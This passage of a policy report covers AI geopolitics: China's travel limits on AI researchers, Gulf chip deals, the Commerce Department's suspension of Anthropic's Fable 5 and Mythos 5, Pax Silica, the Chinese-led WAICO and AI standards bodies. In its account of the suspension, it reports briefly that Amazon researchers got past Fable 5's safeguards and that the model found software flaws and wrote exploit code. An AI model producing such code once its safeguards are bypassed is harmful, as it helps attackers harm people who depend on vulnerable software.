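China reportedly restricts foreign travel by some AI specialists, but nobody outside the government knows how many people the restrictions cover or how often officials refuse permission. Officials plan to add more names over time, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a summary of the Bloomberg report. China had long applied similar limits to nuclear scientists, managers of state companies and some academics. Extending them to private companies makes sense from Beijing's point of view, because those companies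 now employ most of the country's leading AI engineers.

The published rules may still make the practice easier to enforce. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that China could define security offences vaguely and change them easily, and that outsiders would learn only from cases how it uses this power. An engineer who discusses a training method with a foreign colleague may not know whether she has exported controlled technology.

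Including families makes it harder to emigrate in stages. A founder allowed to attend a conference in Singapore has a strong reason to come back if his children are in Beijing, and he cannot send them ahead without telling officials.

### The undoing of the Manus purchase

Beijing will also act after a company has left China, as it did with Manus. The company makes a software agent that carries out tasks such as research and data analysis. Its Chinese founders moved its head office to Singapore in 2025, and Meta then bought it for about $2 billion. In April 2026 the Chinese government ordered the deal undone, and Meta has since begun separating the two companies' operations and data, according to 黃.

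Neither company had its head office in China, but Beijing had power over the deal because Manus's founders are Chinese citizens and engineers in China had developed much of the technology. Meta can return shares and delete data, but its staff cannot forget what they learned from Manus while the two companies were working together. The order to undo the deal will therefore do more to discourage similar sales than to recover what Meta acquired.

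黃 notes that there is no evidence that the purchase of Manus directly caused the exit restrictions, although they seem to follow naturally from it. Bloomberg's first report on Alibaba and DeepSeek described controls that had been in place since early 2026. Both actions discourage Chinese founders from moving a company abroad once it has become valuable. A founder who wants foreign investors may decide it is safer to start the company in Singapore or California.

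### What other countries offer

Britain, Canada, the European Union and the Gulf states have tried to attract researchers who are unsure about the United States or China. Most of their schemes cover science in general, and few governments publish separate results for AI.

Britain's Global Talent visa lets recognised researchers come without a job offer. In June 2025 the government added a £54 million fund to bring in 60 to 80 researchers and team members over five years, about £770,000 for each. But foreign researchers must also pay for the health service in advance. At 2025 rates, a five-year visa cost £766 and the health charge £5,175 (less for children), so a couple with two children faced a bill above £20,000 unless an employer covered it. MacroPolo found that the share of top researchers working in Britain rose slightly between 2019 and 2022, but it is still small.

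Canada has tried to recruit people who hold American work visas. In July 2023 it offered open work permits to 10,000 H-1B holders, and applications reached the limit within two days. This shows strong demand, but applying is much easier than moving, and the scheme was open to H-1B workers in any occupation. In December 2025 the government announced up to C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers. Canada began funding AI research chairs in 2017, but the share of top researchers who earned their first degree in Canada fell between 2019 and 2022 because other countries, above all China, were training many more.

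The European Union announced a €500 million package called Choose Europe in May 2025, with longer grants and extra money for scientists who relocate. The EU's main postdoctoral fellowship scheme received 17,058 applications that year, 65% more than in 2024, though the total includes applicants already in Europe. The scheme had about 1,650 places, enough for only one applicant in ten, so the number of places limited recruitment more than a lack of interest did.

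The Gulf states offer long residence permits, no personal income tax and generous research budgets. The clearest success is the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, which opened with a focus on graduate study. Although the university dates only from 2019, *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) identifies it as one of the notable institutions at NeurIPS 2025 outside China and the United States. It has also opened laboratories in Silicon Valley and Paris, which give it access to people who would not move to Abu Dhabi despite these incentives.

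### The cost of restricting people

Exit controls on researchers keep some AI knowledge in the country, and protecting it even briefly may be worthwhile. If the best methods become common within a year, delaying a researcher's departure by a year protects most of what was secret. But exit controls do not protect what companies publish, and DeepSeek and Alibaba release detailed papers and open-weight models.

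The main drawback of the controls is their effect on people they do not yet cover. A talented graduate can see that if she succeeds at a strategic company, she may one day lose the freedom to travel. She can avoid that risk by leaving before the government notices her. According to 黃, Bloomberg's analysis also raised the possibility that engineers would have to choose early between sensitive work in China and a career abroad.

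A calculation with invented numbers shows how small that reaction could be and still cancel out the gain. Suppose that China restricts 1,000 leading researchers, of whom 2% would otherwise leave each year. The controls keep 20 people a year. If 1,500 new researchers start their careers annually, the country loses as many as it keeps once an extra 1.3% of them go abroad:

20 ÷ 1,500 = 1.3%

If each leading researcher is worth ten beginners, the figure rises to 13%. The case for exit controls therefore weakens as officials extend them beyond a few people with rare knowledge.

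Beijing's controls also deter researchers from returning to China. A Chinese researcher in California who is considering a job at Tencent now has to ask whether he and his family could leave again. Returnees such as Yang Zhilin have been valuable to China, but others may now decide to stay abroad. The controls could thus help the United States keep the researchers that Sheehan and Zhuang studied.

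American restrictions also help China, because Chinese students who cannot get a visa, or expect trouble at the border, are easier for Chinese companies to hire. The United States has more to lose from such restrictions because it depends on foreign researchers far more than China does. In 2019, only 31% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in the United States.

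Each government's restrictions reduce the number of researchers the other loses through its own. If American visas are hard to get, fewer Chinese graduates can respond to Beijing's exit controls by leaving early. More Chinese researchers will stay in the United States despite American suspicion if returning to China means losing the freedom to travel. Some will avoid both countries, which gives Britain, Canada, Europe and the Gulf states their best chance to recruit them.

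It is too early to see any of this in the data. The most useful figure would be the share of new Chinese AI graduates who start a PhD or a first job abroad in 2027 and 2028. If that share rises while American visa policy stays the same, the exit controls are probably driving some graduates out. If it keeps falling, better opportunities in China are probably still outweighing the loss of freedom.

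## Access to American AI on conditions, and China's rival organisation

Governments can also gain influence by supplying AI. A country that relies on American chips and models has a reason to accept American conditions, and since 2025 the US government has asked its customers for investment, security guarantees and political alignment. China, which has less hardware to offer, promotes open-weight models, training and membership of a new organisation in Shanghai.

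### Chips for the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have the money and energy for large data centres, but since October 2023 they have needed US licences to import advanced AI chips. When Trump visited in May 2025, both countries reached agreements that would let them buy far more chips.

The Emirati company G42 is building a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. One gigawatt is for Stargate UAE, a project with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The project's first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year until at least 2027. G42 would get a fifth, and American companies operating in the country would get the rest. Saudi Arabia set up a state-owned AI company, Humain, which planned to buy several hundred thousand Nvidia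 chips over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s.

The approvals announced in 2025 were much smaller. In November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. A rack of 72 draws roughly 140 kilowatts, so 35,000 would use about 68 megawatts, a third of Stargate UAE's first phase. Microsoft, which has its own data centres in the UAE, said that month that it had brought in the equivalent of 21,500 A100s and had licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more. US law keeps licence details confidential, so the public usually learns about deliveries only when a company announces them.

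Even these approvals exceeded what the Biden administration had planned. If each GB300 counts as one B300, 35,000 of them have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 1.9 billion. That is 2.4 times the three-year national limit the AI Diffusion Rule would have set for the UAE or Saudi Arabia, not counting separate allocations to approved companies. The UAE could import half a million chips every year, with a combined TPP of 27 billion, or 34 times the three-year limit.

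In return, the UAE promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as powerful as those at home. It had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and Saudi Arabia raised its own pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion in November 2025. These totals cover much more than AI and would be hard to enforce. The matching requirement has had more effect, because Washington can withhold licences until the UAE invests. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the first licences under the UAE agreement, for American companies' sites, came after the UAE planned to invest the same amount.

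The security conditions require the buyers to prevent diversion of the chips and report how they use them. G42 made its largest concession before the agreement, when it sold its Chinese holdings and removed Huawei equipment from its systems to satisfy the US government. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024.

### American influence or American compute abroad

David Sacks, who helped negotiate the agreements as Trump's AI adviser, argued that Gulf states would turn to Huawei if the United States refused to supply them. The argument was weak in 2025 and 2026, when Huawei could not make enough chips for China. It will be stronger if Huawei has chips to spare later in the decade.

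Critics feared that China would get access to the chips. Sacks replied that a rack weighs about two tons, so an inspector could visit and count them. Counting is a good way to detect smuggling from a few very large campuses, but an inspector cannot tell from it who is using the racks remotely. The November 2026 rule on Chinese customers tries to control that remote use.

It is less clear who would control the data centres in a crisis. The Emirati government could seize a data centre in Abu Dhabi or cut its power, regardless of the contract. But it would then lose access to new chips, and the ones it had seized would be outdated within a few years. The sites are also exposed to attack. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain.

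How much chip exports reduce American computing capacity depends on what limits data centre construction in the United States. While memory and packaging are scarce, every chip sent to Abu Dhabi leaves one fewer for American data centres. If those data centres are waiting for electricity instead, an exported chip is put to use sooner. The Emirati investments in the United States provide money, which the largest American companies already have plenty of, but do not necessarily bring more chips or faster grid connections.

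The president's family also did business with an investment firm chaired by the same Emirati sheikh as G42. The New York Times reported in September 2025 that the firm, MGX, had used $2 billion of a digital currency issued by the Trump family's crypto company shortly before the chip agreement. The newspaper found no evidence that either deal was payment for the other, and the White House denied any conflict of interest. The overlap still makes it harder to judge whether the United States got the best terms it could.

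The United States keeps the most control over chips at sites where an American company is the operator and can cut off a customer. It has less control over chips that G42 or Humain owns. The division of the 500,000 chips between American operators and these Gulf companies therefore matters more for American influence than the total.

### The American AI exports programme

Trump ordered the Commerce Department in July 2025 to create a programme that would offer other countries complete AI systems. A "full-stack" package has five parts:

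- chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
- systems for preparing data
- AI models
- security for the models and the systems they run on
- applications for a particular use, such as health care or farming

Groups of companies propose the packages. Those selected get faster reviews of their export licences, priority access to federal credit, diplomatic support abroad and help from a dedicated team of agencies, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). The faster reviews are valuable only because the United States restricts exports.

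By mid-July 2026, 78 companies had applied to the programme, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). The applicants are prospective sellers, so their number is not much of a guide to demand. Many of the largest AI companies doubted that the incentives would increase their foreign sales much, according to Politico reporting cited in the same article. The closest thing to a full-stack sale is still Stargate UAE, which combines Nvidia's chips, Oracle's cloud services and OpenAI's models. The partners announced it before the programme existed.

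### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, 18 days before applications to the programme closed, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two of the most capable American models, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5, built on the same underlying model, had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work.

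Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

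The table combines the timeline in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) with Lutnick's letters and public statement.

| Date in 2026 | Commerce Department | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | | Releases both models |
| 12 June | Requires a licence for any foreign access | Disables both models for all users |
| 26 June | Exempts "certain trusted partners" for Mythos 5 | Begins restoring Mythos 5 to selected US organisations |
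| 30 June | Withdraws the 12 June controls | Announces new safeguards and commitments to the government |
| 1 July | | Restores access to both models |

The two sides agree on these dates but not on whether the order was justified. Lutnick did not explain the government's concern in his letter. Anthropic says the order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could get from a Chinese model.

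Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He said that the State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to approve such a letter, S&P Global (2026) reported. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had given no details in their first call and had only asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes. Concern about Chinese access may also have influenced the decision. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person familiar with the matter who said that officials suspected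 a China-linked group of having used Mythos.

Lutnick's letter treated access to a model over the internet as an export, a new legal basis that contradicted BIS's long-held position on remote access, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. An American company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The American government's clearest gain in influence was over American companies. When Anthropic announced the models' return, it promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to help test them and significant compute for government research. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the government, after a request from the administration. Kessler told the committee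 that companies now knew BIS could limit a model's distribution if they did not cooperate voluntarily.

### How allied governments reacted

Leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, met in France the following week. Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy American models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for broad access. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said "It is never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

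Macron was also trying to regain access. He discussed with other leaders and technology executives how "trusted partners" might use the most advanced models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). Many of the angriest European statements came from opposition politicians and former ministers, but Benjamin Haddad, France's minister for Europe, said that Europe could not settle for being a market for technology controlled elsewhere (Rennolds, *'Wake-up call'*, 2026).

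In *The Anthropic episode*, the legal scholar Théodore Christakis argued against calling the order a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at Europe, writing that it might reflect a real security concern or a disproportionate response to one. The facts support him on intent, since the order applied to every foreign country, Americans lost access too, and there is no sign that Washington asked allied governments for anything in return. But a hospital that relies on a model still loses access to it, whatever the motive. In *Import Imperatives*, even the policy researcher Anton Leicht, who favours importing American AI, had described an outright cutoff as a "nuclear option" that would damage the exporter's credibility for years.

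Cameron Kerry, who was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, expects lasting damage. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, Kerry (2026) compares the order with Edward Snowden's disclosures that year about American surveillance, after which Europeans looked for alternatives to American technology. He remembers that the White House initially treated the disclosures purely as a security problem. The comparison also gives some reason to doubt his prediction, since American companies still dominate the European cloud market more than a decade later. Leicht told Axios that Chinese open-weight models would make an attractive backup for some uses, but that no other country was close enough to the United States in chips or data centres to make Washington reconsider.

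Governments' actions that month support Leicht's view. On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, 35 countries endorsed an American statement on the benefits of AI, and the EU joined the US-led group Pax Silica.

### Pax Silica and the EU's entry

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and models. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel as the other first signatories. Brookings counted 24 signatories in September 2026, though ITIF had already counted 25 in August. The members include chip suppliers such as the Netherlands, as well as the UAE and Qatar, which have money and energy, and Kazakhstan, which has minerals. Taiwan makes nearly all leading AI chips, but it attended the first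 summit only as a guest and was not in the June list of members in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

The declaration, which NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces in full, is not binding. Its signatories "encourage" joint projects and intend to cooperate on screening investment. They also recognise the importance of coordinating how they protect sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern". The text does not name China, set deadlines or commit anyone to spending money. Projects have followed, including faster passage through the Panama Canal for related shipments and a manufacturing hub under construction in the Philippines.

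France slowed the EU's entry into Pax Silica. On 27 March 2026 ambassadors from the member states failed to authorise the European Commission to negotiate, because France would have voted against it, according to Agence Europe's *Semiconductors*. France said it was not alone, and Agence Europe's *‘Pax Silica’ and semi-conductors* (2026) reports that seven other countries also wanted clarification and objected to an American refusal to negotiate. According to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*, French critics saw the group as an attempt to colonise Europe. They also thought it contradicted the EU's plans to depend less on foreign technology.

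The Commission had a practical argument for joining Pax Silica: Greece, Finland and Sweden had already signed individually, so staying out would have divided Europe. The Commission promised member states a clearer role in steering the EU's participation, and their ambassadors approved it without discussion on 3 June, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026). France won guarantees about decisions within the EU, but there is no sign that it changed the American declaration.

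The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents membership as contributing to Europe's technological sovereignty. This claim is plausible for minerals, where European companies face Chinese export licensing and could share the cost of new refineries with other members. It is less convincing for AI models, because nothing in the declaration would have prevented the suspension of Fable 5.

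### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed its own international AI body in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, where it will have its head office. The members include China, Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Serbia, Cuba, Indonesia and Brazil. The last two came under new US chip licences in November because of what BIS called a diversion risk. Stan (2026) counts ten African and 12 Asian members in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. None of the G7 countries signed.

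WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation with a founding treaty, whereas Pax Silica is a political declaration. The treaty aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair for all humanity, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan says the members also want to promote open-source collaboration and narrow the digital divide between countries. But these aims are broad and do not require China to give any member chips or models.

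Xi Jinping made more specific promises at the conference the next day. China would provide 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, set up AI cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN, and help 30 countries use its Mazu system for severe weather warnings, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Divided equally among a hundred developing countries, the training places would come to ten per country each year. Ten trained officials a year could still be useful to a small country where no university has an AI department.

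WAICO also offers political recognition to its members, many of which had little say in earlier AI agreements among rich countries. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and told the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table". He called the organisation a natural development of an initiative that Xi proposed in 2023. WAICO is outside the UN system, but his presence gave it some legitimacy.

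China's most useful offer is its open-weight models, which anyone can download, whether or not their country is a member. Moonshot released one of these, Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, in the same week as the conference. Once a government has copied such a model, no foreign government can cut off its access, but it still needs chips to run the model. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, so holding one copy would take ten H200s with 141 gigabytes of memory each. Serving a whole country would take thousands. Open weights therefore make a country less dependent on foreign model providers, but it still depends on chips, most of which are American designs.

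The supply of new Chinese models is not guaranteed either. Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering restrictions on foreign access to some leading models. Beijing could not take back weights people had already downloaded, but users abroad would have to keep using older versions.

### The draft letter to signatories

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration in June and joined WAICO in July. It was the only country known to have joined both at the time, according to a Reuters report of 14 August carried by The Jerusalem Post. Reuters also reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling governments to choose. The draft said that Pax Silica membership "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. It was addressed to the 35 countries that had endorsed the American AI statement, some of which had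 never joined Pax Silica.

The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when Washington meant to send it or whether the text would change. The State Department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". The draft shows what some American officials wanted in August, but it may never have become policy.

If Washington did send the draft, it would add a condition that members had not accepted when they signed the declaration. The declaration calls for members to keep their networks free of control by countries of concern, but does not forbid them from joining other organisations. Brookings points out that the draft does not name China, and that "duplicative initiatives" could include projects that European and Asian allies set up together. Reuters' source, an American official, described a narrower aim, saying that a country could hardly be a trusted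 partner in one technology system while joining a Chinese initiative with a competing vision.

The threat of expulsion would matter most to countries that get something from membership they cannot get elsewhere. Kazakhstan has minerals that the United States wants, so the United States would also lose a supplier by expelling it. A country that hopes for American chips has more reason to comply, but BIS decides on chip licences whether or not the buyer belongs to Pax Silica.

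In November 2026 the United States asked its partners for a more specific commitment, the San Francisco Declaration, which calls for stronger efforts against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of AI technology. The United States signed it with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). The EU did not sign, and neither did the Netherlands, whose exports of chipmaking machines Congress was trying to restrict at the time.

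## Influence over AI standards

A technical standard describes how to build, test or manage a product, so that goods from different companies work together or reach the same quality. Most international standards are voluntary, so a government gains influence either by shaping the text as experts write it or by later making the standard a condition of doing business. China has worked hard to shape the text, while the European Union (EU) relies more on its laws. For AI agents, software that acts on a user's behalf, companies settled on a common protocol before governments or international committees had one ready.

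### How ISO and IEC write a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) accounted for about 85% of international product standards in 2010, according to *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), a report from the United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney. Each country can have one member in each organisation, its national standards body. The American member is a private organisation, while the Chinese member is a government agency. ISO and IEC write AI standards mainly in a joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which they set up in 2017.

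A standard normally goes through five stages:

1. A national member proposes it. The committee votes on whether to start, and several members must promise to send experts.
2. A working group writes a draft. A convenor runs the meetings, and an editor looks after the text.
3. The committee's members comment on the draft, sometimes more than once.
4. National members vote on the revised draft.
5. ISO and IEC publish the standard, after another vote if the text has changed in substance.

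In the fourth stage, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), the parent committee of SC 42, listed 25 participating members at its May plenary. If only those 25 voted, seven votes against would block a draft. The ten EU countries among them could block one by voting together, while China and the United States have one vote each and need other countries to vote with them.

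Countries exert much of their influence over AI standards before the vote. One national member provides the committee's secretariat, which manages the timetable and the documents. The convenor judges when a working group has reached agreement. The editor drafts the text from the group's discussion, and anyone who objects has to persuade the group to change it. A country with many experts can follow every draft and attend overlapping meetings, though the United States Studies Centre points out that a small, motivated team can achieve more than a large, disorganised one. Members have often settled their differences by the time they vote. SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records decisions as unanimous unless it notes otherwise.

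Setting AI standards is slow. In April 2020, SC 42 agreed to hold a ballot on a proposed standard for managing the quality of machine-learning data (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). It approved the project plan that October, and the standard, ISO/IEC 5259-4, came out in 2024 under Chinese leadership.

### The ITU and the IETF

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are states. Companies can join its technical work and submit proposals, but only governments vote on standards that affect policy or regulation. This arrangement suits countries where the state directs industry, and it gives developing countries a forum where their governments already have seats.

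China's influence is more visible in the ITU than in ISO or IEC. Chinese companies' share of annual contributions to ITU telecommunications standards rose from 4% in 2002 to 55% in 2021, according to research cited by the United States Studies Centre. Other participants complained that dozens of poor proposals were overwhelming the ITU's committees. Submitting so many proposals can wear down opponents, but it can also drive away the companies whose products would have to use the standard.

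The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's basic protocols, has no national members. Anyone can join its discussions as an individual, though large technology companies pay many of the participants. Participants look for "rough consensus" instead of counting votes, and they give weight to designs that already work in software. China takes part in all of these bodies. At a meeting in Beijing in April 2026, Huawei reported on SC 42, a state research academy reported on the ITU, and Alibaba reported on the IETF's work on agents, according to *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work.

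Companies complicate any count by country because a multinational can pay for experts in the British, German and Singaporean delegations at the same time. The United States Studies Centre thinks data on employers would be as valuable as data on nationality, but ISO and IEC do not publish them.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

A large buyer can make a standard compulsory for its suppliers. If a hospital group asks every bidder for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, a company without one loses the contract, even though no law requires the certificate. Voluntary standards in China often become compulsory in a similar way. In October 2025 China published a voluntary national standard for assessing how well organisations manage AI risk, and a state institute then announced pilot assessments in software, internet, finance and defence. SESEC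 expects that foreign companies may soon need such an assessment to sell to Chinese customers.

Trade law gives international standards some weight too. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. A country that invents its own test for imported AI products must therefore be ready to explain why. But the exception is broad, and the organization has had no working appeals court since 2019.

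Regulation gives a standard the most force. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows a "harmonised" standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may choose another method but then has to show that the method is good enough. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission checks that a standard reflects the law before publishing a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption applies only once that reference is published.

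### China's leadership posts

The United States Studies Centre assembled more than two decades of data on who leads committees and working groups at international standards bodies. China held 21 leadership posts at ISO in 1998 and 373 in 2023, when only two countries had more. At IEC, China's committee secretariats rose from six in 2012 to 15 in 2024, compared with 38 for Germany and 27 for the United States.

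The countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, still held 84% of the ISO posts in 2023. China held 11.5%, and all other countries held 4.5%. The centre found that China had fewer posts than either its patents or its scientific articles would suggest, while European countries had more. It concluded that China's rise mainly reflected its economy and innovation, and saw no sign yet that China had captured ISO or IEC. A 2022 study commissioned by the US government also found that American companies considered the rules of both organisations robust.

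Critics see China's participation in standards bodies as a state campaign. China has offered subsidies or tax credits for sending experts and submitting proposals, and the body that represents it in ISO and IEC answers to the government. The United States Studies Centre accepts that state support may inflate the number of Chinese patents and articles, in which case China is less underrepresented in standards bodies than it appears. Comparing total posts also cannot detect influence in one important committee, because a post in water management counts as much as one in AI. ISO and IEC publish too little about votes and proposals for anyone to measure influence on the standards directly.

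China's plans support part of the critics' case. According to SESEC (2025), its national AI standards committee wants to submit more proposals to SC 42, take leading roles in governance, trustworthiness and data, and turn Chinese standards into international ones. But Western governments also say that standards should reflect their values and help their companies. A country captures the standards process only if it can push through texts that other members would otherwise reject, and the voting rules make that difficult.

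### Newer counts for SC 42

China's role in the AI committee has grown since the Sydney study. In November 2024, experts from China, Canada, Ireland, Japan and the United States each led one of SC 42's five main working groups. By December 2025 China, which already led the group on the computational side of AI systems, had also taken over the data group from the United States, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). The United States still provides the secretariat and the chair, Wael Diab, whose term runs to the end of 2027, according to ISO.

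China leads at least two of SC 42's 11 working groups, including joint ones. That is 18%, compared with the 11.5% of all ISO posts it held in 2023, but with so few groups, one appointment changes the share by nine percentage points. By the Sydney study's reasoning, China may still be underrepresented, since about 37% of researchers at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 worked in China.

More than 100 Chinese experts were taking part in SC 42 by the end of 2025. They had led six published documents and were leading five more. Only two of the six are full international standards. Two are technical specifications, which ISO and IEC use when a subject is not ready for a full standard, and two are technical reports, which contain no requirements.

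The Chinese government gives much higher figures. In November 2026 its market regulator said that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, 29 on common subjects such as data and security and 49 for particular industries, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Committees other than SC 42 handle much of this work, on subjects such as smart cities, factories and water supply. The total also appears to include unfinished projects, because People's Daily's *中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？* (2026) gives examples that have only just been approved to start. The newspaper's figure of nearly 400 registered Chinese experts also covers AI work across ISO and IEC, not just in SC 42. These numbers are good evidence of effort and strength in industrial uses of AI, but they do not show that China decides what SC 42 publishes.

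China can lead an international standards project without adopting the result. Chinese experts lead SC 42's guidance on the risks of generative AI, and some of them were also drafting a national standard on the same subject in late 2025. At a meeting, an Alibaba Cloud expert told colleagues that they would borrow the international framework but change the technical content so much that the national standard would not count as an adoption. SESEC reports that many at the meeting wanted to publish the Chinese version first.

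### American, Chinese and European programmes

| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main body | NIST | China Electronics Standardization Institute | CEN and CENELEC |
| Subject | AI agents | AI agents | High-risk AI systems |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Guidance that may become voluntary or mandatory standards | Voluntary, with a presumption of conformity once referenced |
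| Milestone | Launched in February 2026 | Agent standards published in two languages in July 2026 | First standard referenced in October 2026 |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wants industry to write the standards for AI agents and Americans to lead the international bodies that discuss them. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* also lists "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" as an aim. The methods described in NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) are more modest. NIST brings companies together, looks for gaps, writes voluntary guidelines and studies how agents can prove their identity, while the National Science Foundation pays for security work on open-source protocols. Talk of dominance may not help a programme that needs foreigners to adopt its results, especially since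 the US government cut off their access to two American models four months after the announcement.

China's plans are more detailed. In 2025 it began work on nine guidance documents for AI agents, seven of which cover how agents identify themselves, find one another, communicate and use tools. After a trial period, officials may turn them into voluntary or mandatory national standards. On 17 July 2026, the day after 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and its partners released standards there for connecting agents, in Chinese and English. The release included open-source code to make the standards compatible with existing protocols (SESEC, *International Forum on AI Standardization Convened at WAIC 2026 in Shanghai*, 2026).

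China is also translating 78 national AI standards into 12 languages, after a first batch of 15 that included Khmer and Lao versions. A regulator in Cambodia or Laos may find it easier to copy a translated standard than to write one, and Chinese suppliers would already comply with it. But countries don't have to adopt the translated standards, and a Chinese official told People's Daily that the country's companies still have considerable trouble with certification abroad.

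### Standards for the EU AI Act

In May 2023, the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI, which includes systems used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). That October they adopted a temporary fast track, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If national members approve a draft at the enquiry stage, the two bodies skip the final vote and hold comments for the next edition. This saves time but risks leaving known faults in the first edition.

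The first completed standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI must have, including documentation and controls over an AI system's life cycle (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The other standards were still in development in October.

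The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed parts of the law, citing late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The rules for uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission has not requested any standards for general-purpose models such as GPT or Gemini. It points their developers to a code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

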